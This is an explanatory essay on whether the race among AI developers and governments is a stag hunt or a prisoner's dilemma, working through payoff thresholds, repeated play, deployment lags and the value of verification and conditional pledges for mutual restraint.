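# When mutual restraint in AI development needs only assurance: stag hunts, verification and conditional pledges

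## What is a stag hunt, and why does it need a different remedy from a prisoner's dilemma?

A stag hunt, or assurance game, is a standard model in game theory in which every party would do best if all cooperated, but each has good reason not to cooperate if it doubts the others will. Political scientists have used it since the 1950s to explain why states with a common interest in peace may still arm against each other. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to the race among companies and governments to build the most capable systems. If that race is a stag hunt, the parties would willingly slow down once they had assurance, meaning justified confidence that the others were slowing down too. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would not be enough, and someone would have to penalize racing.

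The story comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *On the Origin of the Inequality of Mankind* (1754). He imagined early humans hunting a deer. Each of them saw that the hunt would succeed only if he stayed at his post. But if a hare came within reach, he went after it, and once he had caught it, he cared very little that his companions had lost the deer.

Rousseau's hunter chases the hare because he is short-sighted, not because he distrusts the others; Rousseau thought people at that stage hardly considered the next day. In the modern game, the hunters can plan and all prefer venison to hare, and one goes after the hare only if he suspects that another will go first. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, credits the political scientist Kenneth Waltz with borrowing the parable for international relations in 1959 to show how states could fail to reach goals they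 shared. Rousseau had used it to show that some loose cooperation was possible.

In the AI version, the hunters are companies and governments. The companies are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. The governments are those of the United States and China, which regard each other as rivals and can regulate the developers on their own soil. The stag stands for restraint by everybody, where restraint means developing AI more slowly than one could. A pause is restraint that stops the development of more capable models for a time. Pacing is a milder form that lets development continue, but no faster than safety work allows. The hare stands for racing. The stag is preferable because extra time for safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt the winner of the race along with everyone else.

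### The payoffs

Two parties each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. There are four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for what one side gets from each.

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | R | S |
| **This side races** | T | P |

In textbooks, R is the reward for cooperating, T is the temptation to cheat, P is the punishment when both cheat, and S is the sucker's payoff. The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game the parties are in.

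| Game | Order of payoffs | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Restraining together is best of all; restraining alone is worst |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Racing alone is best of all, though restraining together still beats racing together |
| Deadlock | P > R | Racing together beats restraining together |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess and serve longer than if they had both kept quiet.

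Deadlock gets less attention from theorists because there is so little to solve. Oye observes that if the United States and the Soviet Union had both preferred an arms race to arms control, conflict would have been inevitable. Even one side with that preference is enough to remove the shared gain. Oye also passes on Harrison Wagner's advice that someone who sees two parties in conflict should suspect deadlock first, and should ask why they missed their common interest only after checking that they had one. Anyone studying the AI race should do the same.

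### Best replies and equilibria

A best reply is the action that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best reply, so nobody gains by changing course alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) gives a hunter 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Replacing stag with restraint and hare with racing gives one side the following payoffs.

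| Stag hunt | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 | 3 |

Each side does best by doing what the other does. If the other restrains, a side gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If the other races, a side gets 0 by restraining and 3 by racing. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. Both sides are worse off in the second, but it is stable because a side that switches to restraint alone drops from 3 to 0.

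Which of the two outcomes the parties reach depends on what each believes about the other, because the payoffs alone don't settle it. Skyrms points out that a hunter who thinks his partner equally likely to stay or leave should take the hare, because an even chance of 4 is worth only 2, less than the hare's 3. With these payoffs, he should hunt the stag only if he thinks the chance that his partner will stay is above three in four.

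Skyrms's figures for a prisoner's dilemma look similar at first glance.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 3 | 1 |
| **This side races** | 4 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best reply both to restraint (4 against 3) and to racing (2 against 1), so a party's choice doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) attributes the difference between the games to motive, since the prisoner's dilemma has "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". A party in a stag hunt races because it fears what the other will do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race even without that fear, because it gains by racing when the other holds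 back.

### What a promise is worth

Suppose now that the two parties, A and B, can talk beforehand, and that each promises to restrain. No court stands behind the promises.

In the stag hunt, if B believes A's promise to restrain, B's best reply is to restrain too. A knows this and gets 4 for keeping the promise but only 3 for breaking it, so A will keep a promise that B believes. Game theorists call this kind of agreement self-enforcing, because neither side gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B restrains, A gets 3 for keeping the promise and 4 for breaking it, so B's trust makes A surer of gaining a point by cheating.

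An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs enforcement that lowers T below R. Suppose a treaty takes 2 points from a party that races while the other restrains. In the second numerical table, T falls from 4 to 2, and the payoffs become R = 3, T = 2, P = 2 and S = 1, which is the order of a stag hunt. Even where punishment is necessary, it is not sufficient, because racing is still the best reply to racing. The parties still have to convince each other that they will restrain. Skyrms shows that repeated play can bring about the same change, because a party that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow.

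Information cannot replace the penalty in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Even if each side had a perfect view of the other's laboratories, a side that saw its rival holding back would still do better by racing. In a stag hunt, the same view would give both sides most of what they need to hold back.

But B may have no reason to believe A's promise of restraint, a problem that the game theorist Robert Aumann raised and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* recounts. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so someone who plans to hunt hares has no reason to mislead anybody. But suppose hares are easier to catch when nobody else is after them, so that T, the payoff for hunting them alone, is 3.5. Skyrms still counts this as a stag hunt if the effect is small. A party that has decided to race, perhaps out of distrust, now prefers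 that the other side restrain, because it then gets 3.5 instead of 3, and it will promise restraint to bring that about. An honest party would make the same promise, so B can tell from A's promise that A wants B to restrain, but not whether A will.

This objection seems to apply to pledges about AI, since a party that races presumably gains more if its rival has stopped than if it hasn't. The objection does not turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that is confident the other will hold back still has no wish to cheat. But that confidence has to come from something besides the promise.

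### What Sen and Jervis added

The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, compared two many-player games while studying how much a society should save for the future and which policies might lead it to save that amount. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, also compares the two games. In the "isolation paradox", a many-player prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate is each player's best reply whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer universal cooperation to universal refusal. The "assurance problem" is the same except that cooperating is each player's best reply if, and only if, all the others cooperate.

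The name "assurance game" goes back to this article. Sen's condition is also demanding, because if even one party refuses to cooperate, everyone else does best to refuse too. Skyrms recalls David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow while a thousand cannot. Much smaller groups can also have difficulty. If a developer has five rivals, and each is 90 per cent likely to hold back independently of the rest, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent.

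Jervis applied the stag hunt to arms races. In his version, states most prefer mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms race with its high risk of war, and last being disarmed while others are armed (R, T, P, S). His main addition was the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off, whatever the British intended. A hunter who chases a hare only lets his companions down, but a state that arms out of caution also gives its neighbours a new reason to arm.

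Jervis also found a case in which an official had ranked the outcomes himself. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for the British government on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Nicholson weighed the consequences if Britain alone built (T), if Russia alone built (S) and if both built (P), and concluded that building was better on balance. He left out the possibility that neither would build (R). Jervis comments that the omission strongly biased the analysis. That seems, if anything, too mild, because someone who puts no value on R cannot discover that he is in a stag hunt.

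In Jervis's view, the security dilemma depends most on S, the payoff to a state that shows restraint while the other arms. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, but one that cannot will arm at the first ambiguous sign. American officials disagreed in this way over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two camps could have ranked the four outcomes the same way and still disagreed about whether restraint was prudent.

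Jervis argued that when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection can ease the dilemma by relieving immediate worries and warning of future dangers. But he cautioned that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee what a rival will want later.

### Three remedies

A stag hunt calls for remedies that give the parties confidence in each other's restraint, and three come up often in the debate about AI. The first is transparency, where a party shows what it is building and planning so that its rivals need not guess. The second is verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or records that a party does what it agreed to do, so that its rivals need not rely on its word. The third is a conditional pledge, such as a promise to hold back if specified others do the same, which lets a party offer restraint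 without agreeing to hold back alone.

Without penalties or reprisals, these remedies can be enough only if the game is already a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the competition between the United States and China already looks more like a stag hunt than a race. The gains they expect from cooperation are partly commercial and partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. This is plausible, but it shows only that both countries would gain by cooperating (R is above P), which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt also requires R to be above T, which is harder to establish. A country or company with the chance to race ahead while the others held back would have to prefer not to take it.

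## When does a race to build advanced AI have the payoffs of a stag hunt?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. A country that raced to build it while others held back might win an enormous prize, but it might also lose control of the AI and perish along with everyone else. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, uses three numbers to work out when the prize stops being worth the risk.

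The post answers two writers who think the race cannot be stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control treaty would be unstable because countries would be too tempted to break out and take a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country that stops cannot retaliate if its rival builds in secret. Ash thinks stopping makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

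### The threshold

Winning the race is worth W, and losing is worth −W because the winner gains at the loser's expense. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides suffer a catastrophe worth −D. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the expected gains and losses from the race cancel out, leaving each side with an expected payoff of −pD from the risk of catastrophe.

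| Outcome for one side | Payoff |
|---|---|
| R: both restrain | 0 |
| T: it alone races | (1 − p)W − pD |
| P: both race | −pD |
| S: it alone restrains | −(1 − p)W − pD |

For any p between 0 and 1, P is below R and above S, which leaves only a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It is a stag hunt if R is above T, and that happens when pD, the expected loss from catastrophe, exceeds (1 − p)W, the expected gain from winning. Rearranged, the condition for a stag hunt is

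p > W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1 and D = 9), the threshold is 10 per cent.

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

A lone racer with a 95 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 9 gains 0.5 on average. If the chance of losing 9 rises to 20 per cent, the racer loses 1 on average, so a side that trusts the other to hold back would rather hold back too.

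Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right for someone who thinks catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that catastrophe is plausibly at least 99 times as bad, which would lower the threshold to 1 per cent or less. The argument therefore depends on the ratio of D to W as much as on p, and people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about that ratio.

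The formula also weakens Ash's other worry, the horror of losing. Losing affects S and P but not R or T, so however bad it is, it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the more confident a party must be of the other's restraint before it restrains itself.

### If somebody is certain to build it

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, gives a different condition. It models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If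 both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, each country loses c because of the extra danger.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| R: both at baseline | (A + B)/2 |
| T: it alone accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| P: both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c |
| S: it alone stays at baseline | xA + (1 − x)B − c |

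A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When c is larger than the left-hand side, the race has the payoffs of a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. They therefore show what would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but not that it is one, despite their report's title.

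Their result depends heavily on the assumption that exactly one country is certain to build AGI. Restraint in this model can only mean pacing, because one country still builds AGI even if both stay at baseline. Any danger that AGI poses when built carefully is present in all four outcomes, so the only danger that affects the choice is c, the danger that haste adds.

Suppose, for example, that being first is worth 2 more than being second (1 against −1, as before), x is one in four, and a catastrophe again means a loss of 9. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent in a rush and 18 per cent at a careful pace, haste adds an expected loss of 0.18 but an expected gain of 0.5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the same two countries could agree not to build at all, that 20 per cent risk would put them in a stag hunt, since the threshold is 10 per cent. If care cut the risk to 5 per cent,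 haste would add an expected loss of 1.35, and the choice of pace would also be a stag hunt.

Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous however slowly it is built should therefore expect an agreement on pacing to be a prisoner's dilemma and an agreement to pause to be a stag hunt, even though pacing requires less restraint from everybody.

The assumption does help restraint in one respect, because two careful countries each keep an even chance of the prize, whereas neither gets it in a lasting pause. The choice between the models depends mainly on whether a halt would hold. RAND's model is the better guide if some third country would build AGI regardless. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work could allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives.

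*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a more recent RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding shared, cumulative risks to the model, such as misuse and misalignment, could create the conditions for cooperation.

### The case from the racers' own premises

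People who want their country to race often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view with the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They find that it rests on four beliefs: AGI is feasible soon, anyone with sole control of it could dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who has that control, and some rival is racing or soon will be.

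In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this undermines the case for racing. They also assume that states are well informed and care above all about survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers.

The first is war. A superintelligence could dominate a nuclear power only by disabling that country's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival that saw one coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it was finished. The builder might avoid an attack if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It might keep the project secret, though that is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

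The next danger is loss of control, since a system that can overpower any army also threatens the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very fast jump in ability would produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and that methods of control are least likely to keep pace with a fast jump. Even a state that avoided both dangers could lose its political system, because the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign powers.

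These dangers threaten a lone racer too, so they lower T as well as P. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first.) In the threshold formula, the extra dangers increase p. With W = 1 and D = 9, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the only danger is a 5 per cent chance of losing control. An independent 10 per cent chance of an equally ruinous war raises the total risk to 14.5 per cent, which is enough for a stag hunt.

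This argument depends heavily on the premise about survival, though. A state that cares only about survival is no better off winning than it would be if nobody built superintelligence, so its W and its threshold are both 0. That is why Katzke and Futerman can say that any non-negligible danger is enough. A government that also wants supremacy or faster economic growth has a larger W, so the argument applies to it only if the dangers are large enough.

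Their premises don't guarantee restraint either. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds. Assurance that lowered the 20 per cent chance to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

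### Loosening the assumptions

The threshold formula treats a pause as free because it leaves out the money that developers earn from models they release on the way to AGI. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues add the returns that each country receives in every round until AGI arrives. If haste earns more per round than care, the difference adds up over the rounds that the countries expect to wait, so it matters more when AGI is far off. Suppose that a pause costs each side 0.5 in lost income, with W = 1 and D = 9 as before. The threshold for a stag hunt then rises from 10 to 15 per cent. Below about 5.6 per cent, the game is a deadlock, in which both sides would rather race together than pause together.

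A pause may also only postpone the danger. Setting R at 0 assumes that the two sides never build, or build only once the risk has gone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report an argument from its supporters that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and to help with the work. If so, a pause would stop much of the research it was meant to make time for. Suppose the race resumed after a pause with the same 20 per cent risk. R would then be about −1.8, the value of racing together, while T would still be −1, and the stag hunt would be close to a prisoner's dilemma in which waiting gains nothing. To put R back above T, work done during the pause would have to cut the risk below about 11 per cent.

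Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the rest. A smaller advantage for the winner makes racing alone less tempting, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it makes a mutual pause stable under a wider range of conditions. In their model, a state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses can still win safely. By their formula, two evenly matched states under moderate uncertainty will each match the other's pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 0.76 times as bad as winning is good. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.23.

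But losing can also become less bad because the benefits of AI spread to everyone, which makes racing together more attractive. Suppose a government values winning at 10, because it expects AI to cure diseases and slow ageing, and still values losing at −1 and catastrophe at −9. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing together is worth 1.8 to it on average, against 0 for restraint, so it is in deadlock. The same risk put the earlier pair in a stag hunt. This government stays in deadlock until the risk reaches 33 per cent, and it enters a stag hunt only above 53 per cent.

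A prize that large may be realistic for an individual. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether a particular decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The author replied that government officials probably do not reason this way, but the heads of AI companies very well might.

Unequal odds can put the two sides in different games, and which side becomes the obstacle depends on the kind of restraint proposed. Suppose again that W = 1 and D = 9, but that one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both race. At a risk of 5 per cent, racing together is worth 0.12 to this favourite. The favourite, which has more to lose from a halt, is therefore in deadlock, while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma.

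In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses slows down but can still win, and the side that is behind is more tempted to race. With the same 80–20 odds, moderate uncertainty and a winner who takes all, their formulas imply that racing while the other side pauses raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 80 to 89 per cent and the laggard's from 20 to 35. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the frontrunner does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If catastrophe is twice as bad, the laggard will also pause as long as the frontrunner does.

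All these models also leave out the possibility that a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent when one side races and 20 per cent when both do, perhaps because competition makes them careless. With W = 1 and D = 9, a side whose rival is racing gets −1.4 by staying out and −1.8 by racing, so it does better to stay out. But it gets 0.5 by racing alone, so assurance that its rival would hold back would make matters worse by leading it to race. Game theorists call this game chicken.

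### Two estimates, two games

Each party applies the threshold to its own estimate of p, so two parties with the same evidence can be in different games. Suppose that A puts the risk at 5 per cent and B puts it at 20 per cent, and that both have W = 1 and D = 9. A expects to gain 0.5 by racing alone and will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did. But if B knows A's estimate, it expects A to race, and its best reply is to race too, since it expects −1.8 from racing and −2.6 from holding back. Both therefore race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

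Inspections would not help A and B, since they would only confirm that A was racing. Evidence about the danger might help if it raised A's estimate above 10 per cent, and so might a penalty of more than 0.5 for racing while the other side restrains. Openness could therefore change the game for this pair only if it meant sharing research about the risks, which is easily confused with sharing information about one's conduct.

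Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risks and benefits alike, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity. Both teams leave differing beliefs to future work, which is a serious gap in models meant for the United States and China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that most of the people in charge are past the threshold, citing executives' stated risk estimates and a recent mention of the danger by Xi Jinping. That may not be enough, because one capable developer below its own threshold would race, and the best reply of all the others would then be to race too.

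### The price of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose B has stag hunt payoffs, wrongly believes that A does too, and restrains. A races, and B ends up with −2.6 instead of the −1.8 it would have had by racing. By its own estimate, A is 0.5 better off than if it had also restrained. Aschenbrenner and Ash fear this exploitation, and their fear is justified in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that both sides put the risk at 20 per cent, but each believes the other is determined to race. Both race and get −1.8, when both could have had 0. Nothing they see afterwards is likely to correct the mistake, because each sees the other race, as it predicted.

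In the threshold model, a party loses (1 − p)W, here 0.8, if it trusts a rival that cheats, and pD, here 1.8, if it races against a rival that would have held back and the rival responds by racing. A party is in a stag hunt exactly when pD is larger than (1 − p)W. So any party past that threshold loses more by starting a needless race than by being cheated, although it may still judge that being cheated is much more likely.

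Mistaking deadlock for a stag hunt could lead the parties to spend years negotiating inspections for an agreement that at least one of them never wanted. The side that prefers to race could use that time to get ahead.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that even a huge shared danger will not stop a race. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and each side expects the other to press on. Each side then faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it waits or deploys, so that risk does not affect its choice. The same is true in the threshold model, where P and S both contain −pD. If the other side is going to race anyway, racing is better by (1 − p)W, however large D is.

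Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, in which countries choose before the race begins. The conclusion is sound if it is too late for either side to get the other to stop. But assuming that the rival will race leaves R and T out of the comparison, much as Nicholson left R out of his memorandum on the Seistan railway. The size of the catastrophe matters only when a side compares R with T, so an adviser who makes this assumption will recommend racing in a stag hunt as readily as in a prisoner's dilemma.

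## What changes when rivals can watch and answer each other?

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once, without seeing what the other has chosen. Real developers and governments choose repeatedly, and each can see at least part of what the others have done. Skyrms showed that under those conditions a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt.

### Repeating the dilemma

Suppose two sides repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Each side values a payoff in the next round at 0.8 of the same payoff now, either because it is impatient or because there is a 20 per cent chance that the game will end after the current round. With this discount factor, getting 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5.

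Each side picks a plan for the whole game. It can always race, or it can restrain until the other side races and then race for good. If both pick the conditional plan, each gets 3 in every round, which is worth 15. A side that always races against the conditional plan gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 9.

| Total for one side | The other restrains until this side races | The other always races |
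|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains until the other races** | 15 | 4 |
| **This side always races** | 9 | 5 |

These totals are ranked as in a stag hunt. A side that races against the conditional plan gains 2 in the opening round but loses 8 over the rest of the game. A side that tries the conditional plan against a committed racer loses only 1, because it stops restraining after one round. It should therefore try the plan if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other side will do the same.

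This works only if the rivals care enough about the future. With a discount factor below 0.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals also have to respond soon enough. A racer whose rival notices only after three rounds gets 14.8 in total, just short of the 15 it would get from restraint. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the racer gets 16.8 and does better by cheating.

Experiments suggest that people need more favourable conditions to cooperate than the theory implies. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many laboratory studies and found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium. But in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had already found that this is not enough for cooperation to prevail, even among experienced players.

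### Racing ahead of safety

An AI race differs from a series of identical rounds because capabilities accumulate, so a firm that got ahead last year starts this year ahead. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each of two firms chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can see how capable the other's technology is.

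Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while both firms are level with safety or behind it. Once the capability of the more advanced firm (the frontier) passes safety, a disaster can strike at any moment. The risk of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) grows as the frontier gets farther ahead. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

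A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and the firms care about nothing else. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both firms start level with safety and discount the future at rate r, their payoffs per unit of starting profit are

R = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace, advancing at speed g alongside safety, and

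P = 1 / (r − (α − β) + h) if both race.

Here h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing hazard does.

Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and safety currently stand. Their main theorem divides the possibilities into three regions.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
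|---|---|
| Low: h < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; no equilibrium keeps them pacing for good |
| Intermediate: from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| High: h > (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium |

A firm that paces gives up 1 − g of its speed. If both firms pace, each loses some growth from its own progress but avoids some damage from its rival's, so its profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β), which is the lower cutoff. If only one firm paces, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, which is the upper cutoff.

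Below the lower cutoff, the danger matters less to the firms than the growth they would lose by both slowing down, so they prefer to race and the game is a deadlock. Between the cutoffs, they are in a stag hunt. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a firm at the front would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms could either pace together or race together. Pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.3448. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, so it does better to race from the start and get 0.3448.

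The leader loses only about 1.5 per cent by slowing down alone, whereas both firms would gain 16 per cent by pacing together. This example favours restraint, because its hazard of 0.9 is close to the level at which the leader would lose nothing by slowing down alone.

None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that speeds up gains no lead over a rival that sees it and speeds up at once, so T is no higher than P. Fudenberg and Koh confirm this for firms that can also respond to the whole history of the race. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to joint racing. They can do so with the same kind of plan as in the repeated dilemma, in which they pace until someone departs from the agreed path and then race forever.

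### When pacing becomes easier

Faster progress on safety helps, because a firm then gives up less speed by staying level with it. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, which leaves the payoffs in the example unchanged. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.8, and racing stops being an equilibrium. If g falls below 0.1, the firms are in deadlock.

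But Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety work can't always rule out a race. If the hazard grows in proportion to how far the frontier is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly the firms' top speed, because the frontier then pulls away so slowly that racing isn't very dangerous for a long time.

Patience helps when the hazard keeps growing during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers that come later. It makes no difference if the hazard is constant.

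Firms that have already moved ahead of safety must wait for it to catch up, and they lose growth and remain exposed to the danger while they wait. With the flat hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would wait only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise, both would rather keep racing. Two firms that would have been in a stag hunt if they had started level with safety can therefore end up in deadlock if they slow down too late.

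### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, outsiders may not know about a model until its release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag L between a model's development and its release. During this lag, the model earns no profit, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

A firm can now race in secret for a period of length L. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close. This makes T larger. With the flat hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the payoff from racing against a rival that is still pacing becomes

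T = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

| Deployment lag L | T | R | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Stag hunt |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Stag hunt |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Borderline |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The longest lag at which pacing survives is therefore about 0.61 in the model's units of time, which are arbitrary and do not correspond to months or years. A firm that raced in secret for that long would build a lead that made its profits about 84 per cent higher than if it had paced.

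The tolerable lag shrinks quickly as the danger falls. At a flat hazard of 0.6, it is only about 0.09. Below a hazard of 0.5, no lag is short enough, because the firms prefer to race together. At a hazard of 1 or above, pacing holds at any lag, because a firm would do no better by racing even if nobody ever responded.

Secrecy can thus turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without changing how the firms value the outcomes. Transparency would then remove the temptation to cheat as well as reassure them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the company.

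### Stopping for good

A firm that pauses can start again, so its rival cannot be sure what the pause means. In *Racing to Ruin*, two months before *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In this model, only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

Suppose each firm would immediately see the other stop. The race eventually reaches a point at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped, because the danger of going on outweighs the extra profit. Either firm can then end the race by stopping first, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes the frontier past this point.

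This result is stronger than the later model's, in which racing can remain an equilibrium even though the firms see everything. The reason seems to be that after a permanent stop the rival knows what it will face from then on, whereas after a pause it doesn't know what will happen once it catches up. If so, restraint that is hard to reverse could provide some of the assurance that a promise can't.

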